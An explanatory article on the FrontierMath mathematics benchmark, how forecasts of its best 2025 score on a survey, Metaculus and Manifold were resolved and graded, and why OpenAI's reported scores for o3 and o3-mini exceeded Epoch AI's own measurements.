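# Forecasts of FrontierMath scores and the disputes over resolving them

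## What FrontierMath measures and how a forecast about it is settled

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems. It consists of several hundred very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the pace of AI progress, announced it on 8 November 2024, and within weeks forecasters were predicting the best score any AI system would reach on it by the end of 2025. A survey, the forecasting site Metaculus and a prediction market all ran that question. It was hard to settle because people disagreed about which number counted as the score.

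### The problems and their answers

Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems range from computational number theory to algebraic geometry, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). OpenAI paid for the work and can see most of the problems and solutions, as Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. At launch, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The top models already scored above 90% on two older mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH.

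The base set has about 300 problems in three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes them as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems fit for an advanced graduate student. Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems, in mid-2025 and released a corrected version 2 of the whole collection in June 2026. The forecasts for 2025 concern the base set before the correction.

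Every problem asks for an answer that a program can check: a whole number, a matrix, or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A script compares the submission with the known solution, so marking needs no human judgement. But a lucky guess scores as much as a proof. Epoch AI therefore wanted large numbers or complicated objects as answers, and its reviewers checked that someone guessing without doing the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of success.

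In one public sample from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, the task is to compute p(19) for a polynomial p(x) of degree 19. The polynomial must be odd, with real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and −19 as the coefficient of x, and the curve p(x) = p(y) must break up into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Epoch AI's solution uses a theorem of Burnside about groups of permutations to show that p must be a rescaled version of T₁₉, one of the Chebyshev polynomials (a standard family derived from trigonometry). The other conditions give p(x) = 2T₁₉(x/2), so p(19) = 1876572071974094803391179. A 25-digit answer is practically impossible to guess, and a program can check it instantly.

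A solver can get full credit without proving the answer. Someone who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials split in this way can write down the formula without showing that nothing else works. Epoch AI concedes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that solvers can "cheese" problems like this by reaching the answer through informal argument. A mathematician who contributed problems says much the same in the comments on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. That contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a strict design constraint, knew of another contributor who had not fully understood the requirement, and thought the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were.

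The post also complains more broadly that problems with exact answers reveal little about writing proofs, which is what mathematicians mostly care about. Its writer, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tried OpenAI's o3-mini on problems from a Hungarian school competition and judged it about as good as the country's best 8th-grader. OpenAI had reported that the same model solved 32% of FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the benchmark, replied that the 32% came from far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, so the two tests did not examine quite the same system. Still, the link between research ability and FrontierMath scores is weak, so the claim that AI cannot do research mathematics gives a forecaster little reason to expect a low score. The reverse inference is weak too.

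### One test run

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full instructions that Epoch AI provides to a model, which are the same for the base set. The model receives the problem and a note on the type of answer. It may reason at length and run Python code as often as it likes, with the usual numerical and algebraic libraries, but each run is limited to 30 seconds and nothing is saved between runs. The whole conversation is limited to 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit its answer in its next message.

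The model submits its answer to each problem as a short Python function called answer(), which takes no input and has 30 seconds to return the result. The model gets one submission per problem, with no partial credit, and a missing answer counts as wrong. Its score is the share of problems it gets right. The same model can score quite differently with a different scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around it.

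According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models increasingly ran out of tokens during 2025. In November, Epoch AI raised the token budget in its scaffold tenfold and reran a selection of the strongest recent models. Technical failures also affect the scores. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it marked 10 of the 290 private problems in the base set wrong because connection errors persisted after at least ten retries each. This could have lowered the model's score, 38%, by up to 3 points. An earlier Gemini model, which scored 10%, lost 21 problems in this way. Errors were so frequent for DeepSeek-V3.2 that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems instead.

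### The sampling error of a score

Even a run without a hitch gives a number with some luck in it. Suppose that a system has a chance p of solving a problem drawn from some large pool of similar problems, and that the test contains n of them. The standard error of the score, its typical distance from p, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is the number of problems. Epoch AI's own tests use 290 private problems, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI may have run its early tests on an older set of 180, which would give 3.2 points. The table adds Tier 4, which had 48 private problems before the 2026 correction.

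| Problems in the test | Standard error at 25% | Range that covers about 95% of outcomes | Worth of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 3.2 points | 19% to 31% | 0.56 points |
| 290 | 2.5 points | 20% to 30% | 0.34 points |
| 48 | 6.3 points | 13% to 37% | 2.1 points |

The margins that Epoch AI prints beside its scores, such as 38% ±3% on 290 problems and 19% ±6% on 48, match one standard error by this formula. Doubling them gives roughly the 95% range.

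How much this error matters to a forecast depends on the comparison. If the question is about the best score on one particular set, the only chance variation is between runs, because the same model tested twice on the same problems will not get exactly the same ones right. This variation is usually smaller than the formula suggests, since a model solves some problems nearly every time and others never. The full error applies when two scores come from different problems. If equally good systems take separate tests of 180 and 290 problems and score around 25%, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 2.5²), or about 4.1 points, so a gap of 8 points is about the largest that chance would usually produce. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. On sets of these sizes, that gap is more than five standard errors, too large for the draw of problems to explain.

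### What a forecast question fixes

A forecast about FrontierMath needs a quantity, a deadline, and rules for deciding what happened. AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran a survey that asked people to predict the best performance on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part while the survey was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' predictions, opened its own copy of the question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), on 4 December 2024 and scheduled the settlement for 1 January 2026. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, ran a market under the same title.

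The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. They allow any AI system that works under realistic conditions and has no unfair advantage over a human. They exclude pass@k, in which a system submits k answers and gets credit if any of them is right, because mathematicians normally have to commit to a single answer. They also allow a score to be lowered or thrown out if test problems have leaked into a model's training. A score exactly on the border between two of the market's answers counts as the higher one.

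The resolution source is the page or body whose number settles the question. For the Manifold market, it is AI Digest, which does not run FrontierMath tests itself and so would have to use someone else's figure. One trader assumed that Epoch AI's public leaderboard would decide, and another pointed to the rules. They then argued at length about whether a laboratory's own figure should count, which the choice of AI Digest left open.

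The median forecast is the middle value when the forecasts are ranked, so half the forecasters expected more and half expected less. One extreme forecast barely changes it, but the median of a small group can still change a lot over time. The Metaculus question showed a median of 65.7% when it had 15 forecasters, with the middle half of their forecasts between 52% and 78.5%. It later showed 42.4% from 22 forecasters.

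The prediction market Manifold divided the possible scores into bands and let traders bet on each. If a bet pays 1 when the score lands in its band and nothing otherwise, a price of 0.09 means that traders collectively put the chance at about 9%. At one point, prices implied a 57% chance of a score below 35%, a 16% chance of one from 35% to 40%, and a 9% chance of one from 40% to 45%.

To grade a probability after the event, forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Take the question of whether the best score would reach 40% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's survey settled at 40.7%, so the outcome is 1:

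- A forecast of 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 30% gets (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

The usual Brier score for several bands adds up the squared differences across all of them and runs from 0 to 2. If the question settled at 40.7%, the Manifold prices above, including the small ones for the higher bands, would score about 1.19. Equal probabilities for all six bands would score 0.83. A median alone has no Brier score because it gives no probabilities for the bands. The natural measure for a median is its distance from the result, and the survey's median of 40% missed by 0.7 percentage points.

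### Where a dispute can enter

The 40.7% score is near the bottom of its band on Manifold. It matches 118 correct answers out of 290, and 115 would have given 39.7%, in the next band down. A score can easily vary by three problems from run to run by chance, so a small decision at any step from choosing the problems to settling the market could have changed which bets paid.

Settling a forecast depends first on the problems themselves. When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI's second reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 of the problems they sampled. The first public sample, on Artin's conjecture about prime numbers, contained a nonsensical formula for four months before the writer of the LessWrong post reported it. People can also ask which subset a score refers to and whether a developer had seen it. In the test run, the scaffold, the token budget and the handling of failed connections all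 affect the number of problems counted as solved.

The survey's late respondents saw a starting figure of 24% for OpenAI's o3, an estimate based on OpenAI's own testing. The final figure of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose measurements are often somewhat lower. A forecaster who extrapolated from the starting figure was therefore predicting a slightly different quantity from the one that settled the question.

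Last, whoever resolves the question has to accept a score under the written criteria, and sometimes they accept none. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026* covered four benchmarks and drew 143 forecasters. The page shows a figure for three of the benchmarks and "Annulled" for FrontierMath Tier 4.

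## Forecasts for the end of 2025, before and after the o3 announcement

In November 2024 the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reached in a single run. On 20 December OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of about 25%. The announcement raised the starting point for forecasts of the end of 2025 from 2% to about 25%. The best-known claim about these forecasts, that the median was almost exactly right, is based on pooling those made before and after the announcement.

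### Expectations when the best score was 2%

Epoch AI asked Fields medalists Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and International Mathematical Olympiad coach Evan Chen, to assess the problems. All four called them exceptionally challenging. Tao expected that, for the time being, anyone without a specialist at hand would need a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, working with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software to solve them. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, the four expected AI to take several years to solve the hardest problems.

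These opinions are hard to judge right or wrong because none includes a year or a percentage. The remark about several years concerns only the hardest problems. Roughly a quarter of the base set is research-level, so a system could score 25%, or even 70%, without contradicting that remark. Tao's comment about the near term is not limited to the hardest problems. If one takes OpenAI's figure for o3 at face value, his comment held for six weeks after the benchmark's launch.

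AI Digest included Tao's comment in the background notes that people read before answering its survey. The notes, which Binksmith and colleagues reproduce, also gave the 2% score and described the problems as "guessproof". But they included a prediction that OpenAI's o1-preview would do significantly better with more trials. Although it had scored only 1%, it had solved a few problems more reliably than other models when Epoch AI gave each model five attempts. Readers in early December therefore had some reason to think that 2% understated what existing models could do.

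Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, filled in the survey on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement, and finished third on its leaderboard. A year later she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey, with FrontierMath the exception. Her FrontierMath forecast was therefore no higher than the 40.7% that settled the question. She points out that the score jumped about a week after she answered, less than two months after Epoch AI published the benchmark.

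Metaculus opened its version of the question on 4 December. An early, undated copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows five forecasters with a median of 14%. The median had moved by 14.5 points that week, which must have been a fall, since a rise of that size would have started below zero. A best score cannot go down, so anyone who accepted 24% as the current record would have forecast at least that for the following year. The five forecasters probably answered before the o3 announcement or did not believe OpenAI's number.

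The first market on the question at Manifold, a prediction market site, had five bands: 2–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–100%. Four of the five were below 30%, which suggests that the designer expected most of the uncertainty to be there. A copy of the market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, from 18 January 2025, four weeks after the o3 announcement, shows 13 traders, with 89% on the top band and 9% on the band below it. By then Manifold had opened a replacement with higher bands, the lowest of which, 0–35%, covered the old market's four lower bands. Manifold's staff explained that they preferred to add markets as scores exceeded expectations, because a single market with 20 bands would spread the traders' money too thinly.

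### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. It was open for about three weeks before the o3 announcement and a month after it. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. All questions were optional, and 353 people answered the one on FrontierMath. Each gave a median forecast and could add a range they thought 80% likely to contain the result. The headline figure is the median of those medians, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains.

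The respondents were an unrepresentative group, probably readier than most people to believe in rapid AI progress. Of the 73% who claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, which published an analysis of the results, describes such people as fairly common within the AI safety community.

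Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%. The question resolved at 40.7%, based on a run by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's analysis gives the score but doesn't name the system that reached it.

#### The medians before and after o3

Epoch AI also reports that the median forecast was "around 30% below" the final value before the o3 announcement and around 10% too high after it. "30% below" could mean 30 percentage points below 40.7%, which gives a forecast of about 10%, or 30 per cent less than 40.7%, which gives about 28%. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in the survey's interim report in May 2025 that o3's 24% had already exceeded the median forecast from before the announcement, which rules out 28%. Epoch AI must therefore mean percentage points, and on the same reading the later median was about 50%.

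| Respondents | Best score shown to them | Median forecast | Error against 40.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | about 10% | about 30 points too low |
| After o3 | 24% | about 50% | about 10 points too high |
| All together | 2% or 24% | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

AI Digest changed the reference score in its notes from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and marked the new figure as unconfirmed because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the run had cost. People who answered before and after the change were therefore, in practice, answering different questions, and neither group was centred on the pooled median of 40%.

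The leaderboard helps explain the median of about 40%. It ranks 413 people, of whom 138 forecast before o3 and 275 after, so the median is the 207th answer. If all 138 early respondents gave less than 40%, then 69 of the later ones, about a quarter, must have been at or below 40%. If a few early respondents were above 40%, that share would be somewhat larger, perhaps 30%. Epoch AI does not report how the people who answered the FrontierMath question divide between the two groups, so this assumes the same proportion as on the leaderboard. A slightly different split would not change the result much. Nearly all of the early respondents forecast less than about 40%, and most of the later ones forecast more.

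The accuracy of the pooled median therefore depended on when the survey ran relative to the o3 announcement. If OpenAI had announced o3 in the second week of January, most people would have answered when the best reported score was 2%, and the median would have been far lower. If AI Digest had opened the survey on Christmas Day, the median would have been about 50%.

Epoch AI's analysis calls the pooled median "on the money" in its main text, but the before-and-after errors, which it gives only in an appendix, are a better guide to how well people could foresee the score. The early forecasts had missed a jump of more than 20 points that had already happened by January 2025, and there is no general reason to expect the errors in outdated forecasts to offset the enthusiasm of new ones. Someone impressed by o3 that January might still have done well to give some weight to earlier opinions as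 a check on excitement, and in this case that would have worked.

#### How far off the later forecasts were

Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement had a much easier task but still overestimated the best score by about 10 percentage points. They expected it to rise about 26 points over the year from the 24% they had seen, but it rose by less than 17.

Part of the error comes from the 24% baseline, which rested on OpenAI's own test. The highest score Epoch AI has recorded for o3 is about 18.7%. A forecaster who started from 24% and correctly predicted the 22-point gain in Epoch AI's measurements would have arrived at 46%, so the high baseline accounts for about half of the overshoot. The rest seems to come from too much optimism about how quickly scores would rise.

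Epoch AI's analysis describes how its writer made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by December, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. Roughly 25% of the problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level, so he reasoned that if models could soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, the score should approach 25 + 50 = 75%. Simulations of how benchmark scores usually grow, based on the little data then available, also suggested a high score.

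That argument wrongly assumes that models solve all the problems at one level before moving to the next. If they did, a score of 40.7% would mean solving every undergraduate problem and about 31% of the graduate ones. But models reach some answers to hard problems by informal shortcuts and fail on some problems that people consider easy, so the levels are a poor guide to how high a score will get. The writer also thinks he updated too much on o3. It had taken the record from 2% to about 25% within a couple of months of the benchmark's launch, but one large jump is little evidence about the size of the next.

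#### Comparison with the survey's other benchmarks

The accuracy of the same people's forecasts for other benchmarks can help show whether an error of 0.7 points reflects skill. The survey covered three others that are scored as percentages. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs and feature requests from software projects, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld of simple jobs on a computer desktop.

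| Benchmark | Best score shown before o3 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |

The average error across the four benchmarks is about 10 points. An error of that size would have been ordinary on FrontierMath too, and people who forecast after the o3 announcement were off by about that much. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which covers open-ended machine-learning tasks and has its own scale, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

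Of the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question, 132 gave a valid 80% range, and 101 of those ranges (76.5%) contained the actual best score of 40.7%. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for the survey's question about the revenue of AI companies. Although 76.5% is close to 80%, it doesn't show that the forecasters were well calibrated, because a calibration test needs many separate events and all 132 people were forecasting the same one. If the best score had been 55%, the same forecasts would have produced a quite different share. The figure does show that about three quarters of those who gave a range thought 40.7% was a reasonably likely outcome.

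#### The advantage of answering late

The leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much the o3 announcement helped across the whole survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who forecast before o3. So 7 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered before the announcement and 33 after it. If the date had made no difference, one would expect about 13 early respondents among the 40. Two of his colleagues answered after the announcement, and their ranks changed less. Jonas Vollmer was 10th overall and 8th among later respondents, and Thomas Larsen was 16th and 14th.

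Cotra is one of the seven. Her third place, with an answer from before the announcement, is more impressive than the bare rank suggests.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected machine intelligence to arrive soon also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, and Epoch AI uses FrontierMath as its example. But someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away could expect benchmark scores to grow slowly, or to grow quickly and mean little. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who once put the median arrival of general AI at around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

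Epoch AI divided the survey's respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate in forecasting results on the survey's AI research benchmarks, which included FrontierMath. Individual accuracy scores run from about −6 to 2, and higher is better.

| Expected arrival | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
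| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The people with longer timelines did slightly better, but a t-test gives p = 0.39, meaning that two equally good groups would differ by at least this much by chance about two times in five.

People who made different forecasts seem to have been equally accurate because neither high nor low guesses were closer on every benchmark. High guesses did better on OSWorld and Cybench, where results came in well above the median forecast, while low guesses did better on SWE-bench Verified, where the result came in below it. The FrontierMath result fell almost exactly in the middle of the forecasts, so guesses of 50% and 31% missed by about the same distance. With so few benchmarks, any difference in accuracy between the groups was unlikely to show up.

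Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores in 2025 give little support to one date over another for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines match people at everything. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had a median date of 2030 and were about right on benchmark scores. The project writes that "naively" this would indicate that the world is roughly on track for 2030. But the respondents who expected a later date were just as accurate about the scores.

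### The Metaculus questions

The Metaculus forecasters overestimated the score by more than the survey's later respondents did. A copy of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* from 22 February 2025 shows 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%, 25 points above the result. Even the lower quartile, 52%, was 11 points too high. By this time OpenAI had also reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o3, which may have led people to expect rapid progress. But with so few forecasters, three or four very optimistic ones could also account for much of the difference from the survey.

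A copy of the Metaculus page from 24 June 2026 shows 22 forecasters and a latest estimate of 42.4%. That is within 2 points of the result, but it isn't fairly comparable with the survey's median. The survey's respondents had to answer by 20 January, while Metaculus forecasters could revise their estimates until 31 December 2025. Someone who updated in the last weeks of the year could infer most of the answer from the scores already published. The path of the Metaculus median is more informative than its last value. It started far too low at 14%, rose to 65.7% after o3, which was far too high, and fell to 42.4% once scores arrived.

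Metaculus put a simpler question to a much larger group. *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No, according to a copy from 9 September 2026. The best score was 40.7%, far below the threshold. One forecaster argued for a higher probability by citing a recent result of 49%, which was above the score used to resolve the survey. Another argued for a lower probability by citing an estimate that about 10% of the problems contained errors. If that were right, a perfect mathematician would be marked right on only about 90% of the problems, and a system would need about 94% of the sound ones to pass 85%. A third thought that the rules did not allow tools, although Epoch AI's own test lets a model run Python.

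### What the Manifold prices were worth

Manifold's traders assigned probabilities to bands, so their prices can be given a Brier score, summed over the bands. Two sets of prices use the same six bands. The first comes from a small version of the market in which traders could win cash prizes. It had 14 traders and closed on 12 February 2025, and its final prices appear in a copy from 23 February. The second comes from a 29 October 2025 copy of the main market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which then had 113 traders.

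| Band | Cash-prize market, 12 February 2025 | Main market, 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% (the result) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |
| Brier score | 1.00 | 1.19 |

For October the sum is (0.09 − 1)² = 0.828 for the band that won, plus 0.325 for the 57% on the lowest band, plus about 0.037 for the other four. The score is so poor because of the 57%. Spreading the probability equally over the six bands would have scored 0.83, better than either set of prices.

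That comparison is a little unfair to the traders. Their equal spread is more informative than it looks because the bands are narrow between 35% and 50% and very wide at both ends. It puts half of the probability on a 15-point range that the designers had picked out, after o3, as the interesting one, so the choice of bands was in effect already a good forecast.

The Brier score also ignores how near a miss was. Money on 35–40% counts for nothing extra although the result was only 0.7 points above that band. The ranked probability score deals with this. It adds up the bands from the bottom and compares the running totals:

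$$\text{RPS} = \sum_k (P_k - O_k)^2$$

Here Pₖ is the total probability on the lowest k bands, and Oₖ is 1 if the result lies within those bands and 0 otherwise. In October the running totals were 0.57, 0.73, 0.82, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, against outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.90. The February prices score 1.03 and the equal spread scores 0.53. By this measure the traders did improve between February and October, because they went from expecting a result well above 50% to expecting one just under 35%, which was closer to the truth, but they still did worse than the equal spread.

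The result was narrowly above 40%, but even if it had landed just below that, the October prices would have had a Brier score of about 1.05. Only a result under 35% would have given them a good score, about 0.23.

With two months to go, traders put a lot on the lowest band because Epoch AI's own measurements had come in well below the figures OpenAI published, and many traders expected the market to settle on Epoch AI's numbers. One trader who bet higher pointed to an Epoch AI analysis of all the problems that any model had solved in any run. These made up 57% of the benchmark, and Epoch AI put the limit for the existing models, with unlimited attempts, at about 70%. The trader concluded that a single model could arguably reach 70%, given enough resources. Another said they had little more than a vague intuition that OpenAI would release a model at the end of the year that used a great deal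 of computing on each answer.

The combined 57% was a poor forecast of what one model would do, since it counts a problem as solved if any system ever got it right in a single run. It was still a reasonable sign that scores could rise. After the date of these prices, Epoch AI raised the token limit for models tenfold, which may have lifted the scores of those it tested in the last weeks of the year. A trader in October was therefore betting on how Epoch AI would run its test as well as on the models.

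A forecast's Brier score depends on how the market divides the possible results into bands. On 18 January 2025 the 13 traders in the first Manifold market had 89% on its top band, 30–100%, and 40.7% falls in that band. Their Brier score is 0.02, which is nearly perfect, against 0.80 for an equal spread over five bands. They knew no more than the 14 traders in the cash-prize market did three weeks later, but they only had to predict a FrontierMath score above 30%, when OpenAI was already claiming about 25%.

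#### Markets on a single threshold

Manifold also hosted yes-or-no markets, and the best-documented threshold is 80%. Two markets on that threshold ran at the same time, *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* and *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*. The second had several times as many traders. The best score for 2025 was about half of what they required, so a price of p has a Brier score of p².

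| Market | Date of copy | Traders | Price of Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80%, smaller market | 16 April 2025 | 20 | 23% | 0.053 |
| Over 80%, smaller market | 25 July 2025 | 28 | 10% | 0.010 |
| Over 80%, larger market | 2 August 2025 | 112 | 13% | 0.017 |
| Over 80%, both markets | 30 October 2025 | not shown | 4% | 0.002 |

These scores are far better than those for the bands, mostly because the question was easier. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the April price of 23% was too high, because a model would have had to solve nearly all of the graduate-level problems and some of the research-level ones within eight months.

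Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the page that gives the October prices, also lists a market on whether any model would exceed 40% before 2026. It stood at 34% on 30 October. If it settled on the survey's 40.7%, the outcome was Yes and the Brier score is 0.44, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The prices for the bands a day earlier imply 27% for the same event (9 + 8 + 5 + 5). A third market, on the top score as a single number, stood at 46.4 on 30 October, which is hard to reconcile with a 57% chance of ending below 35%. The markets were small, and correcting these inconsistencies earned too little play money for anyone to bother.

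#### The Tier 4 market

The same page has a market on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. Manifold opened it when Epoch AI announced the tier in mid-2025. The best score then was 6.25% (3 of 48 problems), by OpenAI's o4-mini. The market's rules are simpler than those for the survey's question. It uses the results Epoch AI lists for Tier 4 and counts only one submitted answer per problem.

On 30 October 2025 the 11 traders put half of the probability on a best score between 10% and 20%, 28% on 20–30%, 5% on 30–40%, and 3% on anything under 10%. They divided the rest among the bands above 40%.

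The accuracy of the traders' forecast depends on whether GPT-5.2 Pro's run came before the end of December. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%, a difference of 6 problems out of 48. If 19% was still the best score at the end of December, the result fell in the band the traders thought most likely, and their Brier score is about 0.33, much better than the 0.90 for an equal spread over ten bands. If the 31% came in time, the result fell in a band to which they had given a 5% chance, and their Brier score is about 1.23, considerably worse than the equal spread.

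## OpenAI's reported scores and Epoch AI's own measurements

The 24% score that forecasters started from in January 2025 came from a test that OpenAI ran on its own system, without Epoch AI. Over the next few months, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's reasoning models itself. It measured 11% for o3-mini, compared with the more than 32% OpenAI had reported, and about 10% for o3, compared with 25.2%. Epoch AI had little insight into how OpenAI ran its early tests, but figures published later in 2025 explain a good part of the difference.

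### The two bars in the o3 chart

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, one of the company's research leaders, said that every system then on offer scored under 2% on FrontierMath. With o3, he said, "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%", according to the transcript on Coconote. Test time is when a trained system answers questions, so Chen most likely meant that OpenAI had let o3 use far more computing on each problem than it would for an ordinary user.

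The chart had a grey bar for the previous record of 2% and a blue bar in two shades for o3. The lighter part reached 25.2%, and Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI put the darker part at 10% or less. The presenters did not explain the shades, and viewers interpreted them differently.

Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interprets the dark part as a low-compute mode, in which o3 tries each problem 6 times and picks the best result, and the light part as a high-compute mode with 1,000 attempts. Those numbers may come from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark results in the same livestream, where o3's high setting made 1,024 attempts at each task.

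Others thought that the dark part showed the share of problems o3 solved in a single attempt and the light part its share after a majority vote among many attempts. OpenAI used shading that way in its o3-mini announcement six weeks later, where the shaded regions of a chart for a mathematics competition show a majority vote over 64 samples (OpenAI, 2025). On either reading, the 25.2% came from a system that used many times more computing on each problem.

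Majority voting suits FrontierMath particularly well. Suppose a model solves some problem in 15% of its attempts, or about ten times in 64. Answers to FrontierMath problems are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so the wrong ones will rarely match unless the model keeps making the same mistake. The right answer then wins the vote, and the model nearly always solves a problem that it would usually fail in a single attempt. The system still submits only one answer, so this counts as pass@1, not pass@k.

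The dark bar is fairer to compare with the old record of 2%, because that record came from single runs of ordinary models. Measured this way, o3 raised the record about fivefold at most, not twelvefold as the light bar suggested.

### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 with an announcement that included two sets of FrontierMath results. In the text, OpenAI reported that with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in Tier 3, then the hardest tier. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. The chart above the text showed much lower results without tools. Glazer put the single-attempt figure at 10% or less, and the model reached 20% with eight tries.

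Epoch AI tested the public version of o3-mini at high effort and got 11%. Its scaffold also lets a model run Python, so access to Python alone cannot explain the difference from OpenAI's score. In OpenAI's run, o3-mini did nearly as well on Tier 3 as on the whole set, but when Epoch AI ran it at medium effort, it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Whatever OpenAI added seems to have helped most on the harder problems.

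### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI published its results two days later. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives about 10% for o3 and between 15% and 19% for o4-mini. o3 scored slightly below the older o3-mini, although a one-point difference is only about three problems.

In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 15.8% for the released o3 at high reasoning effort, "with python tool only". This falls within the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score for the preview and Epoch AI's April result, about 9 points below OpenAI's score and about 6 points above Epoch AI's.

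Epoch AI's settings may account for most of the second part of the gap, because its highest recorded score for o3 is about 18.7%, above OpenAI's 15.8%. A higher reasoning effort or a larger token budget could explain why o3 scored about 10% in one run and nearly 19% in another. Any explanation for the remaining 9 points must also apply when OpenAI runs both tests.

### Possible causes of the gap

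Epoch AI suggests that its scores may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute, or ran the models on a different set of problems. After o3 was released, another possible explanation was that the model itself had changed.

#### A stronger scaffold

The best evidence that OpenAI's early runs had some advantage comes from its own later scores. The August table gives 15.4% for o4-mini with a Python tool, less than half of what OpenAI claimed in January for o3-mini, also with a Python tool. A newer model of the same class is unlikely to be so much worse at mathematics, so the January run probably used easier problems or something beyond the tool.

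That extra may not have come from the scaffold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems on Epoch AI's scaffold and also 6 in OpenAI's web app, which let it search the web and run code. Together, the two runs solved 8 different problems. This compares Epoch AI's scaffold with an ordinary product, though, and nobody outside OpenAI could make the same comparison with the company's internal scaffold.

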